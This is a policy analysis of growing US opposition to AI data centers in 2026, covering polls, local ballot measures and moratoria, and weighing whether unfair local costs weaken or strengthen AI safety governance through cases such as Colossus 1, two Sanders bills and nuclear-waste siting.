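Two imaginary counties show how these ideas come apart.

In the first case, the commissioners sign a secrecy agreement, sell public land to a developer without telling anyone, and hold a hearing after they have signed the contract. Once the data center opens, property taxes fall by a third and 80% of residents are glad to have it, but its exhaust drifts over a town in the next county.

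In the second, the commissioners give six months' notice, publish independent studies of water and noise, and require pollution controls. They approve the project by four votes to three. Most residents dislike the project then and still do ten years later.

| | Does the company have a social license? | Do residents believe the commissioners had the right to decide? | Did they exercise it legitimately? |
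|---|---|---|---|
| Popular but imposed | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Fair but unpopular | No | Could go either way | Yes |

The company in the first county has a social license because people like the result. That doesn't make up for how the commissioners treated the residents who would have objected, or the town downwind. In the second county, a resident can consistently say that the data center is a mistake and that the commissioners were entitled to approve it. If many residents stop believing that the commissioners have any right to decide, the county loses legitimacy in the descriptive sense, even though it did nothing to deserve that.

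Social license applies to a company or a project, while legitimacy applies to an authority. A company that loses its license can sell the site, and the buyer starts again with the neighbors. If a county loses its legitimacy, it will also have trouble with other decisions, such as the next school budget. Tucson's Project Blue lost its license in 2025, but the council that voted it down may well have gained legitimacy with the residents who had asked it to do so.

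### What the polls find

As late as November 2025, Americans were divided about data centers. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 people in which support for a nearby data center averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the following summer, most polls found a majority against.

Polls report different levels of opposition. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposed in March 2026, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 49% in a survey that ended the same month. Much of the gap comes from the answer choices. Nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side, while many of Annenberg's said they neither supported nor opposed new data centers. The University of Virginia's survey, in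 the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), let people say they had no opinion. The last column of the table excludes undecided respondents.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support | Opposed, of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | US adults | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | about 25% | about 74% |
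| National Security Institute | June | over 3,200 US adults | 65% | about 17% | about 79% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 US adult citizens | 61% | 14% | 81% |

Counted this way, the surveys agree quite well, and opposition rose from about seven in ten to eight in ten in four months. Another difference in wording seems to matter less. Gallup and the National Security Institute told people the data center was for AI, while Annenberg asked about new data centers in general. In August, a poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro found 75% opposed, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Strong support for a local data center was 4%, down from 13% a year earlier.

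*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports on the largest survey, a Pew Research Center poll of 10,548 adults in July and August that asked about the effects of data centers. The share who say data centers are mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% in January to 49%. For home energy costs it rose from 38% to 50%, and for the environment from 39% to 54%. Even the share who think they are mostly bad for local tax revenue rose from 12% to 21%, although revenue is the industry's best argument in places like Loudoun County. Since opinion worsened on all these questions at once, people are probably not weighing each effect separately.

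Support for data centers also drops when people are asked about their own community. In a poll by America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, supporters outnumbered opponents by nine points in general, but opponents led 44% to 35% when the question was about the respondent's own community. Support has also fallen in Virginia, where people have more experience with data centers than anywhere else. Only 35% of the state's voters would be comfortable with a new one in their community (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*).

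Ignorance alone does not explain the opposition to data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) finds that few people claim to know much about data centers and that unfamiliarity adds to their unease. But in Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026), 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Much of what people hear may be one-sided, but these respondents have given the subject some thought.

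A national poll reveals little about any one host community. "Local area" can mean the next street or the far side of the county. Pew has estimated that 38% of Americans already live within five miles of an operating data center, so many people who tell pollsters they oppose having one nearby must already live near one, perhaps without knowing it. These polls also measure social license rather than legitimacy, because they ask whether people want a data center, not whether their council has the right to approve one.

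### The votes of November 3, 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Nearly all went against the industry. Fortune counted 45, and Ballotpedia counted 47 for the year up to mid-November, 46 of them limiting development, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026).

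*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) has the most detailed count. It covers 42 questions specifically about data centers, in 39 jurisdictions, and opponents won every one. Their share of the vote ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. Thirty-two of the questions were binding. Of the 38 jurisdictions that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump got 77% of the two-party vote, 79.7% voted with the opponents.

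Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, is the exception in the other counts. Its measure would have required an independent review, more public information, a hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure applied to all large developments and would not have affected the data center Applied Digital is building there, though headlines called the result a vote for data centers. The mayor, who opposed the measure, also disputes that reading. Harwood turned down a fairer procedure of the kind that residents elsewhere demand, which suggests that most of its voters either trusted their council or didn't want to slow other projects down.

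Measures reach the ballot where people want to contest a data center. In Clarksville, Arkansas, for example, opponents gathered 425 signatures for each of two referendums on a data center's financing, and the town scheduled the votes for December 1. The 39 jurisdictions therefore can't represent the country, but their median result of 77% is close to the 81% who oppose local data centers among people who took a side in Annenberg's summer poll, so selection may not have distorted the results much.

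A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show what people would accept. A moratorium gets votes both from people who want no data center on any terms and from people who would welcome a quiet one with dry cooling and a good tax deal. People who campaign for a local ordinance are also treating their local government as legitimate, because they are relying on its right to make one.

### Moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary stop on new applications or approvals, usually to give officials time to write rules. Miklian counts 603 moratoria and other local restrictions in 445 counties from January 2017 to October 2026, and 534 of them date from 2026.

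Several local governments in North Carolina have paused data center approvals. On October 6, Raleigh's council voted 7–1 to pause approvals of certain large data centers for six months. Durham County adopted a nine-month pause and Orange County a one-year pause, and Charlotte extended its own to as late as October 2027, according to Pačes-Wiles and colleagues. By the summer, New York and Texas had also paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. But states can also take the decision away from towns. Miklian's files contain 438 state bills on data centers, including some that would restrict them and others that would limit local control over them.

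More than half of the counties that adopted restrictions (256 of 445) had no recorded data center project, so many were preparing for one or copying their neighbors. In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction. The monthly rate is higher by about 18 in a thousand during the six months that begin with a project's announcement. Local news can therefore make a difference. Journalists had covered a project by the time it entered the records in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets, and in 40% of counties with fewer. In the 15 counties where reporters gave the date of an upcoming meeting, the median notice was 12 days.

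It is much less clear whether moratoria stop data centers. By October 2026, builders had started on 16% of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, and on 47% of the others. But 86 of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had little time to break ground. When Miklian compares projects from the same month and adjusts for size, the gap shrinks to about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 points lower to 2 points higher. This result is too weak to support the paper's description of early restrictions as the most effective.

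A moratorium often exempts the project that prompted it. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for data centers of 20 MW or more for 180 days in March 2026, but let two projects already in permitting go ahead. In Miklian's data, 17 of 71 projects had started construction in counties with an early restriction and earlier recorded protests, compared with only one of 39 in counties with an early restriction and no recorded protest. Exemptions may explain this surprising difference, because residents tend to organize once a developer has filed a concrete proposal, and by then the project may be exempt.

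### Who counts the blocked projects

Heatmap News found that 20 proposed data centers were canceled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026, twice the previous quarterly record, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026). The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) says opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026) reports that three campaign groups count 268 local opposition groups on Facebook and more than 360,000 people.

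All of the organizations behind these counts have reasons to prefer a big number. Campaigners want to show momentum, and an institute that considers data centers vital to national security wants people to take the problem seriously. Heatmap, a news outlet, also sells data on the risk of local opposition. Dollar totals come from announced budgets, which are often optimistic, and a stalled project may still go ahead. Facebook group membership may overstate opposition because joining takes one click.

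Canceled projects also have more than one cause. Among 24 canceled projects in counties with early restrictions, Miklian finds that the restriction came first in eight cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both came in the same month in six. Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers* attributes many delays to finance and missing parts such as transformers. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, considered aging grids and connection delays a far greater risk to the industry than opposition, but they were writing in February, before most of the moratoria. A blocked project may also move to a county with fewer lawyers, in which case opposition shifts the burden without reducing it.

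### What people are objecting to

The simplest way to find out what concerns people about data centers is to ask them. In Gallup's open-ended question, half of opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills, and most of the rest had concerns about AI. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 1,000 people were asked what would be on their minds, and 58.8% chose energy or water prices, while 50.4% chose environmental harm. Jobs and tax revenue each got about 27%.

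People may give the most respectable-sounding reason for opposing a data center, or the one they heard last, so researchers also look at which beliefs are associated with opposition. In the Salata Institute's survey, people who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. That gap fell by about half after accounting for other beliefs, and expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. But believing that a data center would make local life worse is close to simply not wanting it, so this strong link explains little about why people object.

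Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the polls. In *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills*, Jacobs describes a review by Andy Masley, which finds that people mostly object to local environmental and economic harms. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that people dislike AI, technology companies, big money and construction, and adopt complaints about water afterward. It points out that opposition barely changes when somebody answers the complaints.

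Experiments can do better than either because they change one thing and measure whether opinion changes. The University of Virginia researchers randomly varied whether people judged a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but the National Security Institute concludes that with data centers they were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Its public summary gives no figures, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge.

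The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) offers similar evidence. Of 1,007 likely voters, 57% would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, and 38% would keep it out if safety rules applied. However, the institute campaigns for such rules, and its question prompts people to think about missing safeguards. A promise of any protection might have reduced opposition as much, so a fairer test would compare safety rules with, say, a guarantee on noise.

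Other experiments suggest that concrete terms and facts do matter. In Germany, *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* found that reminding people of digital sovereignty, or national control over computing, hardly raised support, while support varied a lot with other considerations. In the United States, the Rainey Center, a think tank, told voters that modern data centers recycle their water for up to a decade, and net support rose by 31 points. Net support is supporters minus opponents, so a rise that large needs only about 16 in 100 people to switch from opposing to supporting. However, these voters heard only one side, and the claim isn't true of every data center, which someone would point out in a real dispute.

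The best evidence against fear of AI as the main cause of opposition comes from Annenberg. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between spring and summer 2026, while the share of people who expect AI to be bad for the country hardly changed (42%, then 39%). Heavy AI users are much less pessimistic about AI than nonusers, but they are nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60% versus 64%). Dislike of AI could still contribute to the level of opposition, but it doesn't explain the increase well unless people who already disliked AI have only recently connected it with data centers.

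The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. If respondents answered truthfully, paying each resident that much would raise support from about 17% to nearly 60%. But 22% of nonsupporters wanted more than $1 million, which is effectively a refusal.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of unfairness on opposition. In America Is All In's poll, 38% ranked higher utility costs among their top three concerns, and 24% ranked data centers getting cheaper power at working families' expense. The second concern is about both fairness and bills. An experiment could separate the two by telling all participants that a data center will add $5 a month to their bill, then varying whether the data center pays the same increase and whether the council decided in public. If opposition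 varied with these conditions, unfairness would be the cause, because the $5 stayed the same. The mining research makes that result likely, but the data center experiments so far don't test it.

### Is this ordinary resistance to construction?

People object to almost any large building near their homes, and an industry executive could reasonably say that data centers are just the latest example. The November 2025 survey supports this. Local support for data centers fell between support for petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57), and Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judge data centers the way they judge other big projects. The gap between national and local support in America Is All In's poll is also typical of opposition to nearby construction.

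By 2026, people's general dislike of local construction no longer fully explained their opposition to data centers. In Gallup's March survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, 18 points fewer than opposed an AI data center, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. ITIF, a think tank that favors building data centers, published *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites a Heatmap Pro poll in which people would rather live near a coal plant than a data center, even though a coal plant is certainly worse for their lungs. General dislike of construction also can't explain why opinion shifted so quickly, since it presumably didn't change between March and July.

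The opposition extends beyond people's own neighborhoods. In April, fewer than four in ten voters supported building data centers anywhere in the country, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Someone who only wanted them built elsewhere would have said yes. Ordinary resistance to nearby construction probably explains most of the opposition that existed in 2025 and the gap between national and local support. The increase since then needs another explanation, and rising bills, bad publicity and distrust of the companies all fit the timing.

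## Whether unfair local costs weaken AI safety governance

Some people who worry about advanced AI fear that companies are using up the public trust governments will need to make the technology safe. Others think anger about data centers is the best chance in years of getting AI regulated. Both views are about safety-relevant governance, meaning the laws, agencies, inspections and company commitments intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or developers losing control of a model.

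The worried view is easier to test in steps.

1. People see the local costs of data centers as unfair.
2. This makes them less willing to accept the projects.
3. Their distrust spreads to AI companies in general and to the public bodies that approve the projects.
4. Safety-relevant governance needs that wider trust.
5. So unfair local costs weaken safety-relevant governance.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A stronger effect could also push in the opposite direction.

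### Do people object because it is unfair?

People can judge a cost unfair by comparing it with what others gain. The consulting firm Milltown Partners, which advises AI labs, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), 67% cited rising energy bills, and 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. The second complaint is closer to a charge of unfairness, since even someone whose own bill hadn't changed could make it.

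Andy Masley, who found the error in *Empire of AI*, worries about advanced AI but thinks most of this resentment rests on mistakes. Masley argues that people who knew all the costs and benefits of a data center would usually choose to allow it. This is plausible for water use in most places, but much less so for the Southaven turbines. Still, local costs could weaken AI safety governance even if people are wrong to believe they are unfair. Better information might help where people are mistaken, while in Southaven the remedy is pollution control.

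The evidence linking unfairness to opposition comes mostly from the Australian mining research. But a Pew survey found that living near a data center has little effect on people's views of data centers, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). If unfair treatment by a data center were the main cause of opposition, its neighbors should be the angriest.

Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026) reports that Milltown Partners also found that only 8% of opponents say they live near a data center. If 61% of adults are opposed, as in Annenberg's summer poll, opponents living near a data center make up about 5% of adults. Even if they all lost all trust in AI companies, national trust would fall by at most five percentage points. Most of any national effect has to come from people who pay higher bills or have only heard about what happened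 in places like Memphis.

### Does the distrust spread?

A resident who learns that a company installed turbines without telling anyone has reason to doubt its other assurances, including those about its models. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) describes data centers as the physical form of companies people already distrust. In Axios (2026), Milltown Partners calls them a stand-in for anger at an AI future that many Americans don't want but fear they will have to pay for.

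Both descriptions are at least as consistent with people distrusting AI first and then turning against data centers. Annenberg's surveys are the best test so far. People's expectations of AI hardly changed as opposition to data centers grew, whereas they should have worsened if anger at data centers spread easily to AI. Masley also points out that although "big tech" polls badly, Americans mostly view the big data center builders positively when pollsters name them one at a time. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone can like Amazon's deliveries without trusting Amazon to decide whether an AI model is safe.

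Southaven again provides the best evidence about public bodies. Mississippi's regulator exempted the turbines, and the Justice Department then sided with the company in court. *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues* (Stan, 2026) calls the department's move unusual. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) quotes an earlier federal filing that listed "promotion of artificial intelligence infrastructure" among the government's interests. A Memphis resident who followed the case could reasonably doubt that the same government would stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

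That is a reason to expect distrust of regulators, but nobody seems to have published a survey asking the same people about a local data center and about their trust in whoever would regulate AI. People may also judge each authority separately. Someone who no longer trusts Mississippi's air regulator may trust federal courts more after Judge Brown's rulings.

### Anthropic at Colossus 1

Anthropic presents AI safety as its main purpose, so its choice of data centers tests whether local costs damage the credibility of safety promises. On May 6, 2026, it agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, the first xAI data center in Memphis, though SpaceXAI still owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $12.9 billion.

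E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* covered Anthropic's data center deal with xAI alongside the site's history, including an unfinished wastewater plant meant to spare the city's aquifer and more than 30 gas turbines that ran for nearly a year without pollution controls or Clean Air Act permits. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, singled out the site's "particularly bad environmental record."

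Anthropic didn't install those turbines, and xAI had removed the unpermitted ones from Memphis before the deal. The Southaven plant mainly supplies a different data center, Colossus 2. Renting chips that already exist does less new harm than building another campus, and a company that thinks it is safer than its rivals has a reason to want enough computing power to keep up with them. But Anthropic still paid rent to a landlord that was running dozens of turbines without permits a few miles away. Its February promise on electricity prices also doesn't cover Colossus 1, because that site is leased.

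Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covers more than 300 MW of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), but the companies didn't disclose the terms. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, 300 MW would cost about $3.5 billion a year. The $100 million still needed for the water plant would be about ten days' rent. A tenant that large could probably have asked for the plant as a condition of the lease, but whether Anthropic did isn't public.

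Fortune (2026) noted the contrast between Anthropic's emphasis on safety and its need for Musk's data center, but there is no evidence that the deal changed what the public thinks of AI safety. Most people probably don't know who rents Colossus 1. Anthropic asks people to believe that it would accept a large commercial loss to avoid a catastrophe. The risk is that Memphis residents may find this hard to believe if it won't accept a small loss to protect an aquifer.

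### What safety governance needs from the public

Bills and drafts in Congress would create several kinds of safety oversight, and each depends on trust in a different way.

- **Reporting.** Sen. Blackburn's office describes a bill that would make large developers of advanced models report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. An agency can also ask how much computing a training run used, which is a rough guide to what the model may be able to do. Officials have to believe the numbers or be able to check them.
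- **Site inspection.** Training an advanced model takes a large building full of chips, so inspectors can count the chips and compare the site's electricity use with the company's report. They need legal access and the staff to use it.
- **Licensing.** An agency that approves models has to refuse some of them. When it does, the developer will say that the agency is holding back the country, and the refusal will last only if enough voters and lawmakers believe the agency.
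- **Outside checks.** Rep. Obernolte's office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a draft bill, would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department and provides for independent verification organizations. If people think these organizations work for the companies, a clean report will reassure nobody.

None of this requires people to like AI companies, and distrust of a company is usually a reason to inspect it. Bank examiners can do their work whether or not the public likes banks, and an inspector with a legal right of entry doesn't need the neighbors' permission.

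The case that unfair local costs weaken AI safety governance is much stronger for voluntary commitments than for law. A company's promise to test its models before release works only while people believe it, so breaking a promise about turbines or water directly weakens the safety promise. A law can work when people distrust companies, and may even depend on that distrust, but it can't easily work when they distrust the agency that enforces it. Unfair local costs would weaken mandatory safety rules mainly if people came to see regulators as the companies' partners, so for those rules the government's role in Southaven matters more than xAI's.

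### The case that anger helps

The opposite argument also has steps.

1. Data centers make AI visible to people who would otherwise ignore it.
2. Anger at the local costs leads people to organize, and politicians respond.
3. Some of this pressure becomes demand for rules on AI itself.
4. Those rules make severe harm less likely.
5. So anger over local costs strengthens safety-relevant governance.

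Good evidence supports the first two steps. Hundreds of people went to a hearing about turbines, while few will go to a meeting about how a model behaves in a laboratory test. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that more than 800 groups in 49 states oppose some 1,500 planned data centers. Advocates of AI regulation have never had a local membership on that scale. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes these groups as the diverse, nonpartisan coalition that many on the left have always wanted.

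Anger can also make moderate rules look attractive. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Public First Action, which favors AI safeguards, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the White House doesn't get the limited regulation it wants, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." A company that fears a national ban on construction may accept safety tests. This works only if the threat of a ban is credible and the moderate rules address severe harm.

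The pressure is much less certain to turn into demand for rules on AI itself. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that many people would drop their opposition to a data center in return for safety rules, but its wording encouraged that answer. Masley notes that when people write out their own reasons for opposing data centers, very few mention anything like the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who wants lower bills may be satisfied by a new electricity rate and stop coming to meetings.

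The last step could fail even if the others hold. Politicians under pressure want something they can pass and explain quickly, and a pause on data center construction is easier to explain than a licensing system for models. Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, suspects that the companies are counting on this. On that view, they can withstand losing many individual sites, and fights over sites distract their opponents from the larger question of who controls AI.

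### Two federal bills

Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored one bill to ban data center construction and another to ban a kind of AI, so the two bills are a useful test of whether one demand leads to the other.

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, apparently including work already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and also sites above 20 MW with very dense racks or liquid cooling. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that

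- require federal approval of AI products before release,
- share AI's economic gains with workers, and
- keep new data centers from raising bills or harming the environment, deny them subsidies, require union jobs, and let affected communities reject them.

The community veto could give people in southern Memphis a power that no current law gives them, if "communities that would be affected" includes communities across a state line.

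Mother Jones (2026) observed that, unlike most state proposals, the bill addresses AI safety as a whole. But its safety provisions are mostly instructions for a future Congress. The part that would take effect immediately requires the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise and jobs, and lets it issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The reporting list does not include the number of chips at a site or the models trained there. An expert could estimate a site's computing power from its energy use, but inspectors would have no clear mandate to ask about its models.

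Even sympathetic readers disagree about how much the moratorium bill is about AI safety. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticizes the moratorium but accepts that Sanders's concern about AI risk is genuine. When a reader objected that the bill opens with warnings about job loss and human extinction, the writer replied in the comments that the public statement led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs. The sponsors seem to have thought those concerns would persuade more people.

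In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill about AI systems themselves, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The term also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is broad enough that it might include models companies already sell.

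After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing such a system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's supporters include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

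The sequence from one bill to the next is fairly weak evidence that anger at data centers grows into demand for AI rules, because Sanders was already warning about AI's dangers when he proposed the first moratorium in December 2025. The local movement gave those warnings a bigger audience. In February 2026, after Denver announced a pause, Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had called the proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite" only months earlier.

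Neither bill is close to becoming law, and anger has changed what politicians propose much more than what Congress passes. Cappelletti thinks the superintelligence ban is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Brookings found that the moratorium had gained little support, partly because members of both parties fear falling behind China.

### Should safety advocates join the neighbors?

People who want strict rules on advanced AI disagree about whether to support local opponents of data centers. Some would back local bans in return for a clause on untested models, mainly to get people talking about those models. Masley thinks the backlash is neutral to somewhat negative for safety but is very uncertain. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, oppose a US ban on data centers. The dispute mostly concerns three risks.

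**Rules aimed at data centers may miss the dangerous systems.** Masley estimates that companies train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Blocking other sites makes AI slower and more expensive for users but has little effect on training. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on new data centers in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere.

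A national ban would do more, but Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms. They note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Over roughly seven years, that is a fall of

$$\left(\frac{43{,}000}{73}\right)^{1/7} \approx 2.5\text{-fold a year.}$$

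Cheaper and faster chips account for some of the fall, and a ban on new buildings would slow their use. But developers could keep improving models on the hardware they already have. This is a strong objection to using a building ban instead of rules on models, but not to having both.

Masley worries that voters won't insist on both. A politician who has passed a moratorium can claim to have dealt with AI, and anyone who then proposes model testing seems to be asking for a second AI law. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a related criticism from the left, calling blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that leaves democratic oversight undone.

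**Projects may move to places with weaker protection.** The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that some developers have responded to local opposition by moving to neighboring districts with weaker rules, citing a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute concludes that the moratorium should be national. Leahy and Alfour argue that a national ban would likewise send companies abroad, where American inspectors can't go, and would amount to "unilateral disarmament" unless other countries joined.

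The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by banning the export of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover union jobs and the sharing of AI's gains as well as safety, so hardly any country would qualify, and even allies would have little chance of escaping the ban. The ban also wouldn't stop China from using its own chips. Masley criticizes state bans but accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls could be good governance, and the Sanders bill is closer to such a moratorium than to the state bans.

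Opposition could also change the kind of site companies build. A few enormous campuses are easy to find, and Masley notes that their heat is visible from far away. If local bans pushed companies toward many smaller buildings, inspectors would have more trouble finding where training happens. For now, communication delays limit this shift by keeping a training run's chips close together.

**Opposition to data centers has not split along party lines so far, but it may.** Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a leading figure of the populist right, have found common cause against data centers. Most of the places that voted for restrictions in November had voted for Trump. But Spotlight PA suggests that the issue may be in a "pre-partisan phase", like climate change before it became a test of party loyalty. The National Security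 Institute finds majority opposition in all groups, strongest among Democrats. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that support fell most among Democrats between January and July.

If people come to see safety rules as part of a Democratic campaign against data centers, Republicans may reject the rules along with the campaign. Trump told the United Nations in September that any "globalist scheme to control" AI was unacceptable. A bill from Sanders and Casar, two leading progressives, makes it easier for his allies to treat safety as a partisan demand. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group whose head appeals to conservative readers, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the bill and asked for a more measured approach.

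On balance, safety advocates have little to gain from adopting arguments about water that they think are wrong. Masley argues convincingly that they already ask people to believe surprising things, and so need a reputation for accuracy. They can still work with residents of Southaven, whose complaint about unpermitted turbines is well founded. The residents want an agency to measure what a powerful company is doing and stop it if necessary, which is close to what safety advocates want for AI models.

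### Yucca Mountain and Sweden's volunteers

Governments have spent decades asking communities to accept nuclear waste, and their record gives both arguments a test.

In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several sites for a permanent nuclear waste repository. In 1987, before the comparison was finished, Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill." Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. The Obama administration abandoned the project after about $15 billion of spending, and the waste is still at more than 70 sites around the country.

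The proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain fits the argument that unfair local costs weaken safety governance well. Nevadans thought the burden was unfair, fought the project, and distrusted the Department of Energy, which ran it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues argued in *Science* in 1991 that this distrust was a central obstacle to the repository. In 2015, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff completed a review that found the design met most safety requirements, but the project did not resume. Nye County, which contains the site, had supported it throughout.

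But Nevada's opposition, which kept the repository from being built, also made its safety rule much stricter. The EPA had set a standard that protected people from radiation for 10,000 years, and Nevada challenged it in court. A federal appeals court threw out the time limit in 2004, and the EPA extended protection to a million years.

Sweden's search for a nuclear waste site also began badly. After protesters confronted test drillers in the 1980s, the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, started asking for volunteers. Two northern towns, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums in the 1990s, and SKB left. Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which already had nuclear plants, then competed for the repository. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009, the town's council agreed in 2020, and construction began in 2025. SKB had also promised investment to both towns, and it gave three-quarters of it to Oskarshamn,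 which was not chosen. Finland took a similar approach. The town of Eurajoki had a legal veto, its council voted yes by 20 to 7 in 2000, and Finland has since built its repository there.

The Nordic cases suggest that a real right to refuse can make acceptance last, since voters in Storuman and Malå saw the company leave when they said no. But the cases can't prove this, because the towns that agreed already had reactors, nuclear jobs and long experience of the industry, and people in both countries trust their governments more than Americans do.

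The analogy with data centers fails in several other ways. A repository is itself a safety measure, so blocking one leaves dangerous waste where it is, while blocking a data center removes no protection against dangerous AI. A repository also needs suitable rock, but a data center can move to another county within months, so its developer has less reason to earn lasting consent from any one place. A leak from a repository would harm people nearby, whereas a dangerous AI model could do harm anywhere. The Energy Department both chose the nuclear site and promised that it would be safe, but the county that approves a data center will probably have nothing to do with the agency that checks the models, so distrust is less likely to spread to safety regulators. Southaven is an exception, because the federal government is defending the turbines in court and would also have to police the company's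 models.

### What data would decide

The two arguments make different predictions, but only if a survey separates trust in companies, trust in agencies and support for specific safety rules.

| What researchers could measure | If unfair costs weaken governance | If they strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies after a local dispute | Falls | Also falls |
| Trust in a federal AI regulator | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
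| Support for testing models before release | Falls, or people doubt it would work | Rises |
| Support for model rules after a moratorium passes | Falls, because people think the job is done | Rises, because people want to go further |

The first row, which commentators cite most, can't show which argument is right, because both imply that a badly treated community will trust AI companies less.

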